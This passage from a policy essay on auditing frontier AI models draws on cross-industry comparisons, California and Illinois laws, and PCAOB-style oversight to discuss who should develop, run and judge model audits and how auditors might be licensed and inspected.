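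These credentials could gain more influence than they deserve. SB 813 directs California's agency to avoid duplication where feasible by accepting audits that companies commissioned for similar requirements. Mondaq expects this to help companies that have already paid for an ISO 42001 or similar audit, though they would still need to identify and fill the gaps. For a frontier model, such an audit would leave a very large gap because it doesn't cover testing the model itself.

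### How nine other industries divide the work

Older industries have also had to decide which checks to leave to private auditors and which to give to officials. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine cases:

- the safety certification of civil aircraft
- the authorisation of devices that use radio frequencies
- cybersecurity at nuclear power plants
- cybersecurity at government contractors
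- cybersecurity in the bulk power system
- large online platforms
- the annual reports of public companies
- the risks of financial securities
- the approval of medical software

The platforms case is European and the others are American. In each case, the researchers divided the work into three tasks: developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. Aviation officials are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials judge only the auditors.

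Officials tended to do more when the information was sensitive, the company's claims were expensive to verify, the risks were poorly understood, and a failure would hurt people outside the company. The paper calls audits under these conditions critical. Officials also did more in industries with only a few large firms. Frontier AI has all of these features.

From these cases Stein and colleagues derive a logic with three steps:

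1. Judge how critical each part of the audit is. The more critical it is, the stronger the case for a public body, or for an auditor that a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, expertise and access to do that part efficiently, or could build them up. This counts for more when the part is less critical.
3. Choose an auditor for each part on the basis of the first two answers.

The paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need gray-box or white-box access. Private firms could do most governance and security audits, and black-box tests, under public supervision. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this, though the paper calls its staffing estimates rough.

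The study shows who audits in these industries but doesn't measure how well they do it. To make a recommendation, the researchers assume that a regime works when the auditor suits the conditions. The aviation case shows why that assumption is risky. American officials had delegated much of the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Some measurements are also crude. The researchers judged how well people understood an industry's risks partly by the length of its ISO standards. Matching auditors to conditions is still a useful way to divide up an audit, because different auditors can do different parts.

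### The logic applied to a biological-weapons claim

An earlier example was a developer's claim that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons. To develop an audit of that claim, somebody has to write down the steps an attacker would find hardest, and that list is itself dangerous. To collect the evidence, testers need a version of the model without safeguards. To judge the evidence, they have to decide how much extra help is tolerable, even though the people at risk have no say. All three tasks are critical by the paper's definition, so the first step points to a government institute.

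A government has the legal powers and may have classified information about real attackers, but it is short of people. SecureBio knows the biology, while another evaluator may be better at elicitation. The government's institute could therefore set the criteria, judge the result, and appoint those two groups to write the tasks and run the model on secure premises. The developer would not choose them. A private firm could still check compliance with the company's release policy, which is much less sensitive.

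If the developer wants to release the model in six weeks, the institute won't have time to recruit the staff it lacks. The argument for building up public expertise is sensible over several years but doesn't help with this release. The institute would have to trust the private groups' judgement more than is recommended in the first step, or ask the developer to wait.

By the same logic, the Illinois law looks more reasonable. Its annual audit mainly covers compliance and internal controls, which private auditors can handle under supervision, but it is no substitute for testing the model. California's November proposal comes closer to what model testing requires, because the state would set the standards and see everything the testers found.

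### License auditors now, or wait?

Before California passed AB 1405, the state's Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version "premature". According to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings, the Chamber's representative argued that there were no agreed standards for judging AI auditors, so a register of them could lead to poor audits and distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to audited financial statements, without which he thought business would not work. The Chamber represents companies that might have to pay for audits, but its point about standards was fair, and the final law doesn't fully address it.

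Licensing can fail in two ways. It can exclude capable people, for example by requiring an accounting qualification or years of formal audits that nobody in a new field has done. It can also approve weak auditors, who then look more trustworthy. In an invented example, 40 groups apply for a licence, ten of them capable and 30 weak, and officials reading their paperwork pass 80% of the capable groups and 30% of the weak ones. Eight capable groups and nine weak ones get licences. Weak groups make up 75% of applicants but 53% of licence holders, which helps anyone who picks a licensed auditor at random.

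But a company that wants an easy audit can choose any of the nine weak groups, and it gets a state-approved report, which it could not have got before. As long as developers choose their own auditors, the quality of the worst licensed auditor matters more than the average. Companies can also choose weak auditors in an open market, but those reports have no official approval, so readers have a reason to be suspicious.

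Testing applicants on planted faults, as one would test an auditing tool, would separate capable groups from weak ones much better than paperwork. Officials could give applicants ten models, each with a planted fault, and pass those that found at least six. If a capable group finds each fault 80% of the time and a weak group 30% of the time, about 97% of capable groups would pass and only about 5% of weak ones. On average, between one and two of the 30 weak groups would pass, instead of nine. The test would take each applicant days or weeks, and it would need new faults each time so that applicants couldn't use answers shared by earlier ones. It also wouldn't measure skill at interviewing staff. But it would let a small group prove its ability without formal credentials, and a famous firm could fail it.

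Licences could also be specific to a task. A biosecurity group could be licensed to write tests on pathogens without showing that it can audit a company's accounts or network security, and a lead auditor would have to show that the team as a whole could do every part of the audit. Stein and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to concentrate on one or two areas of auditing. Compulsory licences for all audit work would be premature while there are so few auditors. The case for licensing is much stronger for audits that a law requires or that protect a company in court, because the public relies on the result and the company has most to gain from a lenient auditor.

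### Inspecting the auditors

California's advisers want the state to revoke the licences of auditors who lack technical expertise. This would require checking auditors after they are licensed, because an application from three years earlier won't show whether they lack expertise now. One proposal is to create a permanent body, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect AI auditors' work.

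Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. Firms that audit public companies must register with it. The board writes auditing standards, inspects finished audits and can punish firms that break the rules. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the working papers to see whether the evidence supported the firm's opinion. The board is funded mainly by compulsory fees on public companies, so an audit firm can't cut off the board's income.

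An inspector of AI auditors could use the file on the biological-weapons claim to check which version of the model the auditor tested, how many attempts it made and whether those attempts really differed. The inspector could then repeat part of the test. If a skilled elicitor got a dangerous answer within a day, after the auditor had reported that the model couldn't give one, the auditor would have to explain why its own test had missed it. The developer would have to keep the tested version available, and the inspector would need much the same access as the auditor had.

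The PCAOB's inspection results show why a licence is not enough to ensure a good audit. Its inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they examined in 2023, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors choose riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is presumably lower. Still, these firms were all registered, the accountants in charge were licensed, and they had to follow standards far more detailed than any that exist for frontier AI.

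An inspection body would recruit from the same few hundred people as the evaluators do, though it would need fewer of them, since examining an audit takes less time than doing one. It would also have to deal with friendships and job offers between inspectors and auditors. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using leaked lists of the audits that PCAOB inspectors planned to examine, which it had obtained through people it had hired from the PCAOB. Frontier auditing is such a small field that nearly every inspector would know the people under inspection. But there would be only a handful of major audits a year, so inspectors could examine all of them, and a leaked list would give auditors no advantage.
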